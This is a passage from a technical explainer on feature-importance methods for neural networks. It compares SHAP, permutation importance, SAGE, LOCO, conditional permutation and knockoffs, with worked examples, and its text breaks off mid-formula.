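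Part of this disagreement may arise because RENTT's global score gives every region equal weight, however few examples the region contains. Suppose the average contributions of two features are $(2, 1)$ in a region with 999 examples and $(0, 10)$ in a region with one. RENTT's global scores are $(1, 5.5)$, which rank the second feature first. Averaging over the examples instead gives about $(2.0, 1.0)$, which reverses the order.

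The tree allows a more convincing check, because SHAP should give the same scores for the network and its equivalent tree. On classification tasks, however, both SHAP and LIME scores differed between the two models by 14% to 277% of their average size. Exact SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs and the background data, so the SHAP differences point to estimation error or the software, not to Shapley's formula.

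### Features inside a language model

Researchers now also apply attribution to the internal features of language models. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. This second network rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of those features, only a few of which are active at a time.

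The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. SHAP, IG and gradient times input scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output. To check the scores, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

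Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation with the size of these effects of 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. IG did equally well. On the neural probe, the attribution methods correlated more closely with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that affect GPT-2.

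The averaged scores didn't predict the direction of the effects at all, but this is weak evidence about SHAP, because signed scores cancel when averaged over evaluation data that resemble the background data. For the linear probe, the average score is the feature's weight times the difference between its means in the two samples, and that difference is mostly sampling noise. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, but they still correlated only weakly with the effect of removing a feature. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlations were 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction with the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural probe.

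The researchers also edited sentences to create known changes. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP may also miss deletions because it compares the edited sentence with an average one, in which most features are inactive, so a feature that has disappeared doesn't stand out. The bird experiments had a similar problem with missing watermarks.

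The low correlations also depend on comparing two models, since the scores explain the probe and the interventions change GPT-2. The SHAP scores are exact for the linear probe, so their weak match with the intervention results suggests that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. For the neural probe, repeating the interventions on the probe would show how much of the mismatch comes from SHAP.

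## When is permutation importance the safer choice for a neural network?

Permutation importance is usually safer than IG or SHAP for finding out which columns of a table a trained network needs to predict accurately. It requires no gradient and no baseline, and it measures importance as a rise in the network's error on examples with known outcomes. It doesn't suit single predictions or pixels, and it can undervalue features that duplicate one another.

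### From random forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes permutation importance, designed for a model of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the data, which leaves some examples out. Breiman shuffled one feature's values among each tree's left-out examples, ran them through the tree again, and combined the votes of all the trees. The feature's score was the percentage increase in wrong classifications.

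In one test, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest retrained on that issue alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16, so that issue was correctly ranked as the most important.

In the late 1990s, researchers tried something similar to permutation importance on neural networks by adding noise to the inputs. Fisher and colleagues later extended Breiman's method for random forests to any fixed model. They shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree, so the method also works for neural networks.

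### Running it on a trained network

1. Set aside test examples that played no part in training, and keep the network's weights fixed.
2. Choose an error measure.
3. For each feature in turn, average the rise in error over about 30 different shuffles, leaving the other features as they are.
4. Calculate an interval for each score.

*Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) describes using held-out data as a general recommendation. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can be enough if the class of models is simple enough for the number of examples, but this gives little reason to rely on training data for a large network that can memorize it.

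Counting wrong classifications, as Breiman did, is a coarse measure. If shuffling lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55, the classification is still correct and the count doesn't change. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler dropped this measure in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. With two classes, the margin here falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The log loss, which most classifiers minimize in training, rises from 0.05 to 0.60.

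On average, a random shuffle leaves one example with its original value. With 20 test examples, this lowers the expected scores by 5% but doesn't change their order. Fisher and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over all pairs of different examples. If that takes too long, they split the data in half and swap the feature's values between the halves.

The interval should reflect the limited number of test examples as well as the randomness of the shuffles. Suppose the error rises by an average of 0.05 over 400 test examples, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples. The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.1, and more shuffles would do little to narrow it.

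### What the score avoids

Because there is no baseline, nobody can reverse the ranking by choosing a different one. Adding the same function to every class score, which can reverse an IG ranking, has no effect either, because the error depends only on the probabilities. The calendar year in the loan model, which IG with a zero baseline could rank first despite its weight of only 0.01, gets a tiny score. In a linear model that predicts well, the permutation importance for squared error is

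$$\text{PI}_j = 2\,w_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j),$$

which is about 0.0006 for a year that varies evenly from 2019 to 2024.

Permutation importance is exactly zero for a feature that the network ignores. If the network uses a feature that is unrelated to the outcome and the other features, that feature's importance is zero on average on held-out data.

This is especially useful when a network has overfitted. Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus a random part, and $x_2$ is pure noise. In a training set of four examples, $x_2$ happens to equal the random part, so the network learns $f = x_1 + x_2$ and fits the training data perfectly. On four test examples, it does much worse:

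| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Random part | Outcome | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average error is 2, whereas a network that used only $x_1$ would have an error of 1. If both sets contain every combination of 1 and −1 for the two features, and we average over all pairs of different examples, the scores are:

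| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, training or test data | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance, training data | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Permutation importance, test data | 2.67 | 0 |

Only the last row separates the signal from the noise. Permutation importance on the training data ranks the noise as high as the signal, as SHAP does.

The same applies to a network trained on shuffled labels. If the test labels also carry no signal and the features are independent of one another, every feature scores zero on average. Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the network has learned $x_1 - x_2$ from meaningless labels. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the variance of the predictions from 1 to 2, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 for squared error. If the network has learned $x_1 + x_2$, shuffling $x_1$ lowers the variance from 3 to 2, and the score is −1.

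A clearly negative score can also mean that the network has learned a real relationship with the wrong sign. If the outcome is $x_1$, with a variance of 1, and the network predicts $-0.5x_1$, the squared error is 2.25 before shuffling and 1.25 afterwards. The score is −1, and the ratio that Fisher and colleagues use is 0.56. They point out that a ratio below 1 often means that a better model could ignore the feature, and here always predicting zero would reduce the error to 1.

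### Change in output and change in error

For squared error, we can split permutation importance into two parts. Writing $\tilde f$ for the prediction after shuffling feature $j$, we get

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \tilde f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f)(f - \tilde f)\big].$$

The first term is the size of the change in the predictions, which we can calculate without knowing any outcomes. The second term depends on how that change relates to the network's existing errors. On the test data in the overfitting example, the two terms for $x_2$ are 2.67 and −2.67. They cancel, so shuffling $x_2$ changes the predictions a lot but doesn't make them less accurate.

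An auditor should therefore report the first term, while a scientist studying the outcome needs both. For the best possible model, the second term is zero, so the two measures agree. Datta and colleagues proposed a measure like the first term in 2016, which Fisher and colleagues mention.

### Conditions for using it

Permutation importance is suitable only for global questions, about which features the network relies on across a dataset. To calculate the error for a single applicant, we need the true outcome, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Even when the outcome is known, the rise in error for one example depends on which replacement value the shuffle assigned and on how wrong the network was before the shuffle.

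Permutation importance also needs each feature to have a fixed meaning, as age and income do. The fifth word of a review may be "not" in one review and "the" in another, so shuffling it measures the importance of the fifth position rather than of either word. Shuffling a column that records whether the review contains a negation would be more informative.

Another problem with single pixels is that their neighbours carry much the same information. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, calculated permutation importance for a network that recognizes MNIST digits. The scores were noisy, and many were negative in the central region, where the digits are.

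The features should depend on each other only weakly, because shuffling can create combinations of values that never occur, such as a two-metre-tall infant. The theory of Paillard and colleagues assumes that every combination has some chance of occurring. Violating this assumption doesn't always do much damage. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) found that extrapolating to unrealistic combinations had little effect on the scores of a neural network for Boston house prices.

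Finally, the network has to predict well, or we can learn little about the outcome from its errors. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* shows how hard this can be to establish. Its neural network had a typical error of 5.8 on the test data, while always predicting the training average gave 6.6. But the test set contained only 20 experiments, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two errors ran from 0.63 to 1.21, so the network may have been no better than the training average.

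All five models in the study ranked communication between players first, which is fairly strong evidence that it matters. The order of the other features varied between models. The study's intervals for permutation importance account for the randomness of the 30 shuffles but not for the small size of the test set, so the intervals make the lower ranks look more certain than they are.

### Redundant features and rare cases

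A high permutation importance score shows that the trained model relies on a feature, but the feature may add nothing to what the others provide. In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 2 scored highest, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error to 29.4%, because it repeats part of the information in variable 2, while adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%.

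Redundancy can also make scores too low. Suppose the outcome is $X + 0.2W$, where $X$ and $W$ are independent, each with variance 1. The table contains ten identical copies of $X$, and the network uses their average. Shuffling one copy changes the prediction by a tenth as much as shuffling $X$ would, so the mean squared error rises by only a hundredth as much. Each copy therefore scores 0.02, while $W$ scores 0.08 and ranks first. Shuffling all ten copies together gives the group its correct score of 2.

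Features that matter only in rare cases also score low. Suppose a medical condition affects 1% of patients and raises the predicted risk score by 1, and another feature with a variance of 1 has a weight of 0.2 for everyone. The condition scores about 0.02 and the other feature 0.08. With 200 test patients, only about two would have the condition, so its score would also be very uncertain.

We can measure the condition's importance for affected patients by drawing replacement values from all patients and averaging the rise in error over only the affected ones. The condition then scores 0.99 and ranks first for them. Shuffling only among the affected patients doesn't help, because they all have the same value. Mean absolute SHAP also gives the condition a low global rank, but affected patients' local SHAP scores show its effect without any extra step.

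### SAGE: Shapley values for error

Covert and colleagues introduced SAGE to combine Shapley's way of sharing credit with importance based on error. The value of a set of features is the amount by which knowing them reduces the average error:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \mathbb{E}[f(X)])\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\big].$$

Here $f_S$ is the network's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. SAGE averages each feature's contribution to $v$ over all orders in which the features can be added, as SHAP does for contributions to a single prediction.

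For the model $x_1^2x_2$ with uniform data and squared error, knowing $x_1$ alone is worth 0.022, knowing $x_2$ alone 0.009, and knowing both 0.039. The SAGE scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[0.0222 + (0.0389 - 0.0093)\big] \approx 0.026, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[0.0093 + (0.0389 - 0.0222)\big] \approx 0.013 .$$

They add up to 0.039, the total error that the model removes. The permutation scores were 0.059 and 0.033. Half of each, 0.030 and 0.017, is the feature's contribution when it is added last. These halves add up to 0.046, more than the total, because permutation importance counts the interaction between the features in full for both.

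When the features are independent and the model is the best possible one for squared error, halving permutation importance gives exactly the LOCO score, which is the rise in error after retraining without the feature. Permutation importance therefore converges to a meaningful property of the population under these conditions. This limits the objection from Paillard and colleagues, who call it a heuristic because they find no such convergence in general.

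SAGE handles the ten copies of $X$ better. With marginal sampling, each copy scores 0.1 and $W$ scores 0.04, so the copies rank first. But this ranking is a poor way to choose two features for a smaller model, because the top two are both copies of $X$. The best prediction from two copies has an error of 0.04, while one copy and $W$ together predict the outcome exactly. Sarpong and Commey warn that selecting features with a global Shapley score is a separate decision, and that the score must match the purpose of the selection.

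The choice between conditional and marginal averages also affects SAGE. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* criticizes conditional SAGE for giving credit to a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one. In the paper's example, two features have a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome depends only on the first. For a model that has learned this relationship exactly, the second feature gets 18% of the total conditional SAGE score but a permutation importance of zero. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional averages but use marginal ones in practice, and the marginal version also gives the second feature zero in this example.

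SAGE and permutation scores are not effect sizes. Monke and colleagues trained a network to compute $4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$. SAGE scored $x_1$ at 0.054 and $x_2$ at 0.0027, a ratio of 20 to 1. The researchers expected 4 to 1 and concluded that SAGE misrepresented the relationship between the features. But squared error squares the weights, so the ratio should be 16 to 1 if the features have the same spread. Taking the square roots of the scores gives a ratio closer to 4 to 1.

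SAGE needs many more evaluations than permutation importance because it considers many groups of features. However, in experiments by Covert and colleagues, calculating SHAP values of the error for each example and averaging them took 100 to 10,000 times as many evaluations as SAGE. For a network with a few dozen features, SAGE is worth the extra computation if several features share the same information or interact strongly.

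### Head-to-head results

Covert and colleagues tested whether importance scores predict how well a model performs when retrained on only some of the features. For each dataset, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and correlated performance with the total importance of the features included. For the MNIST network, the correlation was 0.487 for SAGE and 0.486 for permutation importance. For four tabular datasets with other kinds of model, permutation importance had correlations from 0.86 to 0.99, all within about 0.003 of SAGE's. But when they retrained MNIST networks on only the top-ranked pixels, SAGE was the best at finding important pixels. The comparison didn't include mean absolute SHAP or IG.

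The clearest result against permutation comes from *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (Crabbé, Curth and colleagues, 2022), which studied networks that estimate how much a treatment would help each person. These networks should rely on features that determine how well the treatment works, not on features that affect the outcome whether or not a person receives the treatment. The researchers took real features from four datasets, covering cancer patients, twin births, news articles and pregnancies, and simulated the outcomes so that they knew which features were which.

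They then measured what share of the total absolute attribution went to the features that determine the treatment effect. SHAP and IG gave nearly identical results. Feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, did slightly worse, and permutation did substantially worse. The order was the same when the simulated effects were nonlinear.

Crabbé and colleagues measured how much the network's output for each person changed after a shuffle, whereas Breiman measured the change in error. They couldn't calculate an error because no real dataset records the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so the true effect is unknown. Their result is a good reason to prefer SHAP or IG for explaining individual treatment effects, but it doesn't show how well error-based permutation importance ranks features over a whole dataset.

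The paper doesn't explain why permutation did so much worse. Random replacement values make each score noisier, but in a linear model with normally distributed features they raise every feature's average absolute score by the same factor, $\sqrt2$, so the shares should hardly change. The measure also depends on the quality of the network as well as the attribution. If a network wrongly relies on features that don't affect the treatment's benefit, a method that reveals this gets a lower mark. Because the outcomes were simulated, the true effects are available, so error-based permutation importance could be tested directly on the same networks.

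## What goes wrong with permutation importance when features are correlated?

Shuffling one of two correlated features produces inputs unlike any in the training data. Permutation importance counts the network's errors on these inputs like any others, so a feature's score can rise or fall depending on how the network extrapolates.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, $x_3$ is independent of them, all three have variance 1, and the outcome is $x_1 + 0.7x_3$. Here are three networks that predict it perfectly, with their permutation scores for squared error:

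| Network | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + 0.7x_3$ | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.7x_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.7x_3$ | 18 | 8 | 0.98 |

The three networks give the same output for every input that can occur, so they have the same training and test error. Yet $x_3$ ranks second in one, first in another and last in the third. In the middle row, the correlated features score too low because when one is permuted, the network can still use the other. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) warns about this error. In the bottom row, the correlated features score far too high. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a feature's score need not shrink as its correlation with another approaches 1, although the feature then adds almost no information.

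Real datasets contain many such dependencies. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Other features are tied by a formula. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) uses images of light flashes caused by gamma rays, and one feature, DENS, is log₁₀(brightness / (width × length)). If an image's brightness is 1,000 and its width times its length is 10, DENS is 2. If shuffling replaces the brightness with 100 from another image, DENS should be 1, but the shuffled row still has 2.

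### The ten-feature simulation

To find out how much harm extrapolation does, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known formula:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon .$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which we link with a Gaussian copula. We draw two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ and replace each by its quantile, a number between 0 and 1.

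For a model that has learned this formula exactly, we can use the same linear-model result as for the calendar year in the loan example. Shuffling feature $j$ changes the prediction by $\beta_j(\tilde x_j - x_j)$, where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. The other features cancel, and so does the noise on average, which leaves

$$\text{PI}_j = \beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde X_j - X_j)^2\big] = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j) = \frac{2\beta_j^2}{12} = \frac{\beta_j^2}{6},$$

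because a uniform variable on this range has variance $1/12$. The five features with coefficient 1 should therefore score 0.167 each, $x_9$ should score 0.24 and $x_{10}$ 0.375. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't appear in the formula, so it shouldn't affect the ranking.

Hooker and Mentch trained linear models, random forests and networks with one layer of 20 hidden units on 2,000 examples, and calculated the scores on the training data. With $\rho = 0$, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With $\rho = 0.9$, the linear models still did, but the networks and forests ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, even though all five have the same coefficient. The networks and forests often ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_9$ too, although $x_9$ has a larger coefficient.

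More data only partly helped. In another version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the sample size, which ranged from 100 to 5,000 examples. With small samples, any correlation made the two features look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. Large samples removed this effect when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5. The correct average is 4, because the two features tie with $x_8$ for ranks 3 to 5.

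### Why the network's scores rise

In a further experiment, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The networks' predictions differed from one another much more sharply in the corners where one feature is high and the other low. These corners are far from the training data, but shuffling puts many of the points there.

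Such scatter raises the score because squared error includes the variance of the predictions. Suppose a network is accurate on real inputs, but its predictions on the shuffled ones contain random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. These errors add $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the score of $x_1$, raising it from 0.167 to about 0.26, above the score of $x_9$. Random forests fail differently, because in an empty corner each tree predicts from training examples elsewhere. The forest's predictions therefore depend on $x_2$ even when the outcome doesn't.

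### A rerun with a well-fitted network

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same sample size and 50 repetitions. Their networks had an average squared error of about 0.01 on new data. This is the variance of the noise, so no model could do much better. At $\rho = 0.9$, the permutation scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose for the forests but stayed close to their values in the independent case for the networks and the linear models.

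The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hooker and Mentch reported ranks, and five features tie in theory, so even a 1% rise in the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would put them above the other three. They would need a 44% rise to overtake $x_9$. The networks in the rerun had probably learned something close to the true linear formula and therefore extrapolated correctly. Accuracy on new data doesn't guarantee correct extrapolation, because new data from the same source also lack examples in the empty corners. The network $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.7x_3$, for example, has perfect test accuracy but extrapolates incorrectly.

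Borgonovo and colleagues also calculated the true formula's score when $x_1$ is replaced only with values that are plausible given $x_2$. This score falls from 0.167 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.033 at $\rho = 0.9$. By this standard, the network's score of about 0.167 is five times too high, although the network has learned the formula almost perfectly.

### Bad predictions or a different definition?

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019; journal version 2021), a later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, distinguishes two problems. The first is that permutation importance treats each feature as something we can change by itself. Whether that makes sense depends on the application, and improving the network won't settle it. The second is estimation error. The network's bad predictions away from the data make its score differ from the score that the true relationship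 would get under the same definition.

The true formula makes no bad predictions, so the fall from 0.167 to 0.033 is entirely due to the change in definition. The higher value measures how much the outcome changes when $x_1$ changes and everything else stays fixed, while the lower value measures how much $x_1$ adds to what $x_2$ already provides. In Hooker and Mentch's forests, the rise above 0.167 was an error by either definition.

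Hooker and colleagues judge a score by how well it estimates the true relationship between the features and the outcome. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the trained model as given and describes its behaviour. An auditor may have good reason to care about mismatched inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from two sensors and one breaks, the network $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.7x_3$ will fail badly, so their scores of 18 and 8 are a useful warning. The same scores don't help a scientist studying the outcome, because they result from an accident of training.

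### Boston house prices, and a SHAP value of 448

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested three models on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. One model was a neural network with two layers of seven units. All versions of permutation importance ranked access to highways (RAD) and the property tax rate (TAX) highest, followed by the number of rooms and the share of poorer residents. But RAD's ordinary permutation score was about four times its score when the replacement values were consistent with the other features.

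The stable ranking fits the paper's conclusion that extrapolation had little effect on this network. The fourfold gap doesn't contradict that conclusion. RAD and TAX are strongly correlated, so by the ten-feature formula the restricted score would be much lower even if the network extrapolated perfectly. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from bad predictions.

The evidence of bad predictions is much clearer for another model, a linear regression that also includes the product of every pair of features and was the most accurate of the three on test data. Ordinary permutation ranked the share of land zoned for large plots (ZN) first, with a score of about 220. That is larger than the average squared error from predicting each house's value to be that of another house chosen at random, which is about 169, twice the variance of the values. With restricted replacement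 values, ZN's score fell to 0.72, and RAD and TAX came first.

SHAP has the same problem. In the same regression, the tax rate received a SHAP score of 448 for house 63, which has an actual value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0. Marginal SHAP includes impossible houses in its calculation, and the model predicted a value of −1,000 for one of them. Some houses also had scores near −400 for RAD. Checking completeness did not reveal the problem, because huge positive and negative scores can cancel and still add up to the required total of about −16.5.

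The paper reports no comparable SHAP values for the neural network. The regression is an extreme case, since products of features can become very large for combinations that never occur in the data. Still, it shows that replacing permutation importance with marginal SHAP doesn't remove the problem.

### Checking whether extrapolation matters

Two simple checks can help show whether a fix is needed. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of the model's predictions before and after the shuffle. For the Boston regression, shuffling ZN produced a long tail of predictions far outside the range of real house values. The second check, which is particularly suited to neural networks, is to run several networks trained with different seeds on the same shuffled rows. If their predictions differ much more on those rows than on real ones, the importance score depends on predictions that the data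 never constrained.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes a formal test for random forests. The test measures the distance between each shuffled input and the training examples that the forest uses to predict it. A column of random numbers is added before training, and the test checks whether shuffling a real feature moves inputs further from their training examples than shuffling the random column does. With two features at a correlation of 0.75 and six independent ones, the p-values for the correlated pair were at most about 0.0002, while those for the others had medians well above 0.5. The test weakened as the number of features grew towards 250, because all distances become similar in many dimensions.

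A low p-value shows that the model is extrapolating, but its score may still be right, because a linear model of a linear relationship can extrapolate correctly. Foote and Krizanc judged scores against conditional permutation, which mixes the two problems again. In one of their simulations, with two groups of three correlated features and two independent ones, ordinary permutation ranked the independent features last and conditional permutation ranked them first. If the outcome is the plain sum of the eight features, as in their first simulation, all eight tie by the ordinary definition. In that case the forest's ordinary permutation ranking was wrong, but it would also be wrong to claim that the independent features are more important by that definition.

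### What the repairs measure

The repairs avoid impossible inputs, but most of them also change the question. For the true ten-feature formula with $\rho = 0.9$, the exact scores are:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_3$ | $x_7$ | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.042 | None |
| Conditional permutation | 0.034 | 0.167 | 0.042 | A model of each feature given the others |
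| Dropping the feature and retraining (LOCO) | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.021 | A new network for each feature |
| Shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 0.63 for the pair | 0.167 | 0.042 | Choosing the groups |

Conditional permutation and LOCO both rank $x_1$ below $x_7$, although its coefficient is twice as large.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value with one that could plausibly occur alongside the other features. An early version, for random forests, sorts the examples into bins by the correlated features and shuffles only within each bin. For example, it might swap incomes only among people of similar age and education. This works with one or two correlated features. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that with many correlated features, the bins must be wide to contain enough examples, and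 shuffling within wide bins again produces impossible combinations.

Fisher and colleagues suggested predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the residuals, the parts that the prediction misses. This can still leave the possible range. If the predicted value is 0.95 and the residual from another example is 0.2, the new value is 1.15, for a feature that never exceeds 1. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by working on a normal scale:

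1. Replace each value of every feature by its quantile, and each quantile by the matching value of a standard normal variable.
2. Predict the transformed feature $j$ from the other transformed features, using a flexible regression, and calculate the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals across the examples and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to quantiles, and the quantiles to values of the original feature.
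5. Run the unchanged network on these rows and measure the rise in error.

Suppose an example in the simulation has $x_2 = 0.9$. This is 1.28 on the normal scale, so the prediction for $x_1$ on that scale is $0.9 \times 1.28 \approx 1.15$. Adding a shuffled residual of 0.5 gives 1.65, which converts back to $x_1 = 0.95$. Ordinary shuffling could just as easily have given $x_1 = 0.05$.

If a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other, the new rows provably have the same distribution as real ones. In the ten-feature simulation, where this condition holds by design, the scores for the networks nearly matched the conditional target. The method can fail under other kinds of dependence. Foote and Krizanc simulated two features that are the sine and cosine of a random angle, so each pair of values lies on a circle. By symmetry, the average of one feature is the same whatever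 the value of the other, so the regression predicts zero everywhere. The residuals are then the transformed values themselves, and the algorithm becomes ordinary shuffling, which moves points off the circle.

A feature that the network ignores always scores zero, as it doesn't under conditional SHAP. The drawback is that features the network relies on heavily can score almost zero too. For a linear model with two normally distributed features of variance 1, the conditional score is

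$$2\beta_j^2(1 - \rho^2),$$

which vanishes as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional measures anyway. Zhu and Apley consider the underestimate just as harmful as extrapolation, especially if someone may later control the two features separately and break the correlation. The choice depends on whether the reader of the ranking wants to know what the network responds to or what each feature adds to the rest.

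### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, built without looking at the outcome. If we swap a feature with its knockoff, the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs must stay the same. Statisticians invented knockoffs to limit the share of false discoveries when selecting features. To measure a feature's importance, we replace its column with its knockoff and see how much the network's error rises. The replacement values fit the other features, so this measures roughly the same thing as conditional permutation.

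Knockoffs require a model of how all the features vary together, which is hard to estimate for a large table. Borgonovo and colleagues build them on the same normal scale as before, with a similar guarantee. In the ten-feature simulation, knockoffs gave nearly correct conditional scores for the networks. They did much less well on the Boston regression, where the score of ZN was still 54, compared with 0.72 under conditional permutation.

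According to the paper's theory, both methods have the same target when the Gaussian copula assumption holds, so a 75-fold gap between their results suggests that it doesn't hold here. ZN is zero for most of the entries, and tied values have no natural order for mapping them onto a normal distribution. Comparing the two methods is a useful check on the assumption.

### Dropping a feature and retraining

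LOCO avoids extrapolation because it tests both the original network and the retrained one on real inputs. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model, the LOCO score is about half the conditional permutation score. Without $x_1$, the retrained model can at best predict $x_1$ from the other features, so the error rises by $\beta_1^2$ times the variance that this prediction leaves unexplained. Conditional permutation replaces the true value of $x_1$ with another random draw, which counts that variance twice.

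Like ROAR, LOCO measures what a network retrained without the feature can do, not how the original network uses it. It is therefore unsuitable for auditing the original network but useful for deciding whether to keep collecting a feature. However, two copies of a feature both score zero, so we should drop one and recalculate before dropping the other.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain to show the difference between contributing to predictions and being indispensable. Let $x_2$ be $x_1$ plus noise, $x_3$ be $x_2$ plus noise, and the outcome be $x_3$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and each noise term have variance 1. Once we know $x_3$, the other two features add nothing, so the LOCO scores are $(0, 0, 1)$. Shapley's formula divides the reduction in error into $(0.33, 0.83, 1.83)$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ do help when $x_3$ is unknown. MinShap takes each feature's smallest contribution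 over all orders in which features can be added, instead of the average, so redundant features score zero.

They also warn that LOCO can be unreliable when features depend strongly on each other or interact in complicated ways. One reason is that the true scores are then small, and the difference between two separately trained networks contains noise from both. Averaging over ten seeds for a table of 30 features takes 310 training runs, including ten with all the features.

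Another option is to shuffle a column and retrain on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of features the same. Hooker and Mentch did this with random forests that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining, probably because the data also include how warm it felt. Someone picking features from the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful. Hooker and colleagues add that retraining on shuffled columns can also mislead when the outcome is mostly noise, because adding a meaningless column sometimes improves a model. Ideally, they would replace the feature with plausible values and then retrain, though this requires the work of both repairs.

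### Small steps instead of shuffles

Zhu and Apley want a score that stays close to the coefficients without evaluating the model far from the data. They divide a feature's range into short intervals. For the examples in each interval, they move only that feature from the lower end to the upper end and record the change in output. Adding up these changes across the intervals gives a set of curves, and the score is the variance of the curves' values. In a linear model, the score is $\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$, half the ordinary permutation score, regardless of how correlated the features are. The method also takes much less computation than repeated shuffling.

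Short steps help when the network is smooth and the features still vary somewhat independently. They don't help when features are exact copies, because any step in $x_1$ alone leads away from the data. For the network $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.7x_3$, the scores are 9, 4 and 0.49, which rank the features in the same order as shuffling did.

### Shuffling a group together

If we shuffle $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, giving each row both values from the same other row, we preserve their relationship. In the opening example, the pair then scores 2 for all three networks and $x_3$ scores 0.98, so the ranking no longer depends on how a network divides its weight between copies. For the telescope images, we would shuffle brightness, width, length and DENS as one group.

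For a linear model, the score of a pair is

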